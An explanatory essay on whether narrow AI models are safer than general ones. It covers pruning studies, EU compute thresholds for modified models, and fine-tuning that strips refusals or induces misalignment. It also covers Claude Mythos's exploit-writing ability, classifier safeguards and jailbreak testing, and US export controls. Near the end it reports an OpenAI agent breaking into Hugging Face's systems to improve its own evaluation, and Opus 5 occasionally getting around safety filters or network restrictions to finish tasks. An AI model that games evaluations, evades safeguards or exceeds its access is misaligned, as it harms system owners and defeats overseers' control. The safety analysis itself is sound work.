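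In the other test, the narrow task was to predict the next token in Python programs. Pruning a Llama model with about a billion parameters and then retraining it on Python took much less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate an eight-billion-parameter Llama. This is partly because the comparison doesn't count the data used in the pruned model's original training. A company that can download a general model for free still has a good reason to prune it, since it doesn't have to repeat that training.

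In the Python test, removing parts of the model at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. This is discouraging for safety because it means the method didn't find a set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

Michaud and colleagues also didn't check what the pruned Llama could still do besides Python, or whether the digit network could still recognise odd numbers, a limitation they acknowledge. The tests therefore show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small specialist, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it. Only the artificial puzzles show that modifying a network to make it narrow can remove its other skills, and even there the developer had to deliberately train the network to lose them.

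Whether this could work on a leading model depends on what makes the model intelligent. If it has a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the few that a product needs. If it uses one general method of reasoning for every subject, the paper suggests that a specialist as strong as the original may have to keep most of the original model.

### How little training it takes

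The EU makes a company responsible for a model it adapts if the changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The experiments here come nowhere near that. A third of the 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is about 183 billion, and for a model of fixed size compute is roughly proportional to tokens. If each example of code has 500 tokens, the changes compare with the limit like this:

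| Change, applied to a model of that size | Tokens | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 120 examples of secure code, enough to realign GPT-4o | 60,000 | 0.00003% |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | 3 million | 0.002% |
| Hostile retraining on biology | 305 million | 0.17% |

The shares would be even smaller for a large commercial model. Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on about 24 trillion tokens, so the one-third limit is 8 trillion, and the biology retraining would use 0.004% of that limit. The Commission could still judge a modification by its effects, but a company that relies on the one-third figure can weaken a model's refusals, or undo its unlearning, without taking on any of the duties for the model.

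Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this. Betley's secure and insecure data sets contain answers to the same requests, so training on either takes about the same compute, but only the insecure set made the model misaligned. A limit low enough to cover training on the insecure set would also cover nearly every clinic, law firm and startup that fine-tunes a model for a harmless job.

A test of the finished product would tell the two apart if it included requests that resemble the training data. Seth and colleagues point out that the company that did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to run such a test, because the original developer may never see the modified version. Filtering, however, has to happen before pre-training, so only the original developer can do it, and a duty to filter would have to fall on that developer.

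## Claude Mythos and the hacking skill of general models

A developer can filter a subject out of the training data only if it knows in advance which abilities to worry about and where they come from. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was extremely good at hacking even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to hack. It is the strongest evidence so far that a model's breadth is a reason for concern.

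Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that received access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

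### What the tests found

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in part of the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

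They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means taking full control of the program. Opus 4.6 got past grade 2 once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten targets, all fully up to date.

The model doesn't need an expert user. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit the next morning. It is also cheaper than hiring skilled people. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

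*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found that the model was more capable than earlier ones, in a field that was already improving quickly. The gain was largest on simulated attacks with many steps.

### How the skill carries over

Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking ability to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. Repairing a program and attacking it both require knowing how it can fail, so a developer who trains a model only for legitimate work can still end up with one that is good at attacks.

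A steady gain in general skill can also look like a sudden gain in hacking. Suppose a model must get 5 steps right to fix a flaw and 20 to write an exploit, and it gets each step right 80% of the time. It will fix 0.8^5, or 33%, of the flaws and exploit 0.8^20, or about 1%. A better model that gets each step right 95% of the time will fix 77% and exploit 36%. The fix rate has a little more than doubled, while the exploit rate has grown about thirtyfold. These numbers are invented, and a real model can often retry a failed step, but the Firefox results roughly follow this pattern.

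Anthropic also tested how well its models could predict whether genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, again with no explicit training for the task. This complicates the evidence from specialised biology tools, because a general model may sometimes replace such a tool instead of just helping a beginner to run it.

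### Was the jump real?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each half of hacking.

The jump in exploit-writing skill was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on some older tests.

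The practical gain in finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, helped by Anthropic's credits, and an older model would have found more flaws on a bigger budget too. A startup called AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.)

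Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this half of the work lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

So the clearest improvement was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders use exploits too, mainly to confirm that a flaw is real, but they can often fix a flaw without one.

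The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size. If that is right, other developers who build general models of that size should get similar hacking skill, whether they want it or not.

### Would a coding model have been safer?

Coding is a main source of hacking skill, so a company that built only a coding assistant might have had much the same problem. Nobody seems to have tested this on a leading model trained only for code. The closest evidence comes from Claude Opus 5, a general model that Anthropic released in July. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training the model on hacking tasks.

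Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for these tests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| The same software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
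| Simulated attacks with several stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was not deliberately trained to find flaws, but it found them about twice as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and almost as often as Mythos 5. It was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, though it wrote six times as many for Firefox as Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated networks with no active defenders, and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside.

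Anthropic's restraint in training may not explain the remaining gap. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 on hacking tasks, and the two models may differ in size and in many other ways. ITPro reports that Anthropic went further with an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and tried to reduce its hacking ability during training. Even if that worked, general progress may soon make up for the lost ability, as it seems to have done in Opus 5.

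A model trained only for code would probably be worse at hacking than Mythos. A full attack takes planning as well as programming, and an amateur would struggle to use a model that couldn't follow requests in ordinary language. But programmers also want an assistant that can plan, work alone for hours and understand plain instructions, so a developer competing for their business would have good reason to add those abilities back.

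Filtering the training data looks less promising for hacking than it did for dangerous biology, because few other skills seem to depend on knowledge of dangerous biology. A developer could leave out articles on how to write exploits, but a model that can identify why programs fail might still work out much of what those articles teach.

A law that treated coding models lightly because they are narrow would therefore exempt a main source of the danger. The EU's guidelines partly avoid this by counting code as language, but a company could still try to claim the exemption for narrow models.

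### Restricting the product

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for the organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Opus 4.8, a weaker but still very capable model, answers these requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

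Fable 5 is an unusual case of narrowness by deployment because it blocks a few uses and permits the rest. Anthropic could therefore afford the restrictions, since it kept nearly all of the market for a general model, which it would have lost by building a narrow one.

The filters worked well in early tests. When testers didn't try to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, and found none. But the UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule such tricks out completely. The model still has the hacking skill, so the protection depends on the filters and the security around the model itself.

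### What part the government played

No rule seems to have required the April restriction. Anthropic said it restricted the model because of the danger of misuse, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary motive. OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

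Anthropic did have legal duties at the time. It has a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and it was discussing the model with American officials. But both sets of rules mostly require a company to assess its risks and explain how it manages them, and the EU couldn't yet enforce its rules. The Glasswing announcement doesn't cite either set.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, five times the later price of Opus 5, so fewer customers would have wanted it anyway. Explaining the June release, an Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its safeguards.

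On 12 June, three days after that release, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody. The order followed a report of a way around one of the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was minor and that other public models could do the same things. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

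The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had by then worked with officials on a stricter classifier, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 had returned first to a group of American organisations, with the government's approval.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions for this, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't meet these conditions. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

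Government pressure therefore led Anthropic to make an already restricted product somewhat narrower. A shutdown also affects a developer's choice far more than compliance costs do. If a model earned $10 million a day (an invented figure), 18 days offline would cost its maker $180 million, more than 100 times The Future Society's highest estimate for complying with the EU's draft rules. The threat of another shutdown is a strong reason to limit what the public can do with a general model, but a weak reason to build a narrow one, because a stricter filter was enough to bring Fable 5 back.

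Some customers, however, wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions, according to the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In September Anthropic loosened the safeguards, which cut interventions by 85% on medical and biology questions and by roughly 60% on cybersecurity for some users.

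Anthropic also widened access to the less restricted models. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 was available in its security product. In October, it opened three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

### Attacks that nobody requests

Access rules and filters mainly defend against people who want to do harm, but the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was trying to do better on its own evaluation. Stan describes the break-in as the first documented case of its kind.

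Anthropic has seen much milder behaviour in its own models. When staff used Opus 5 internally, it tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that monitoring checked. It did so to finish the task a user had given it, so the user's request could be innocent. Anthropic also has to switch off its safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, so the model is least restricted during these tests.

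A specialised coding agent with the same skill and access could presumably do this too, just as an agent assembled from narrow parts can make a fraudulent payment. But the developer of a general model may not have expected it to have the skill. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.
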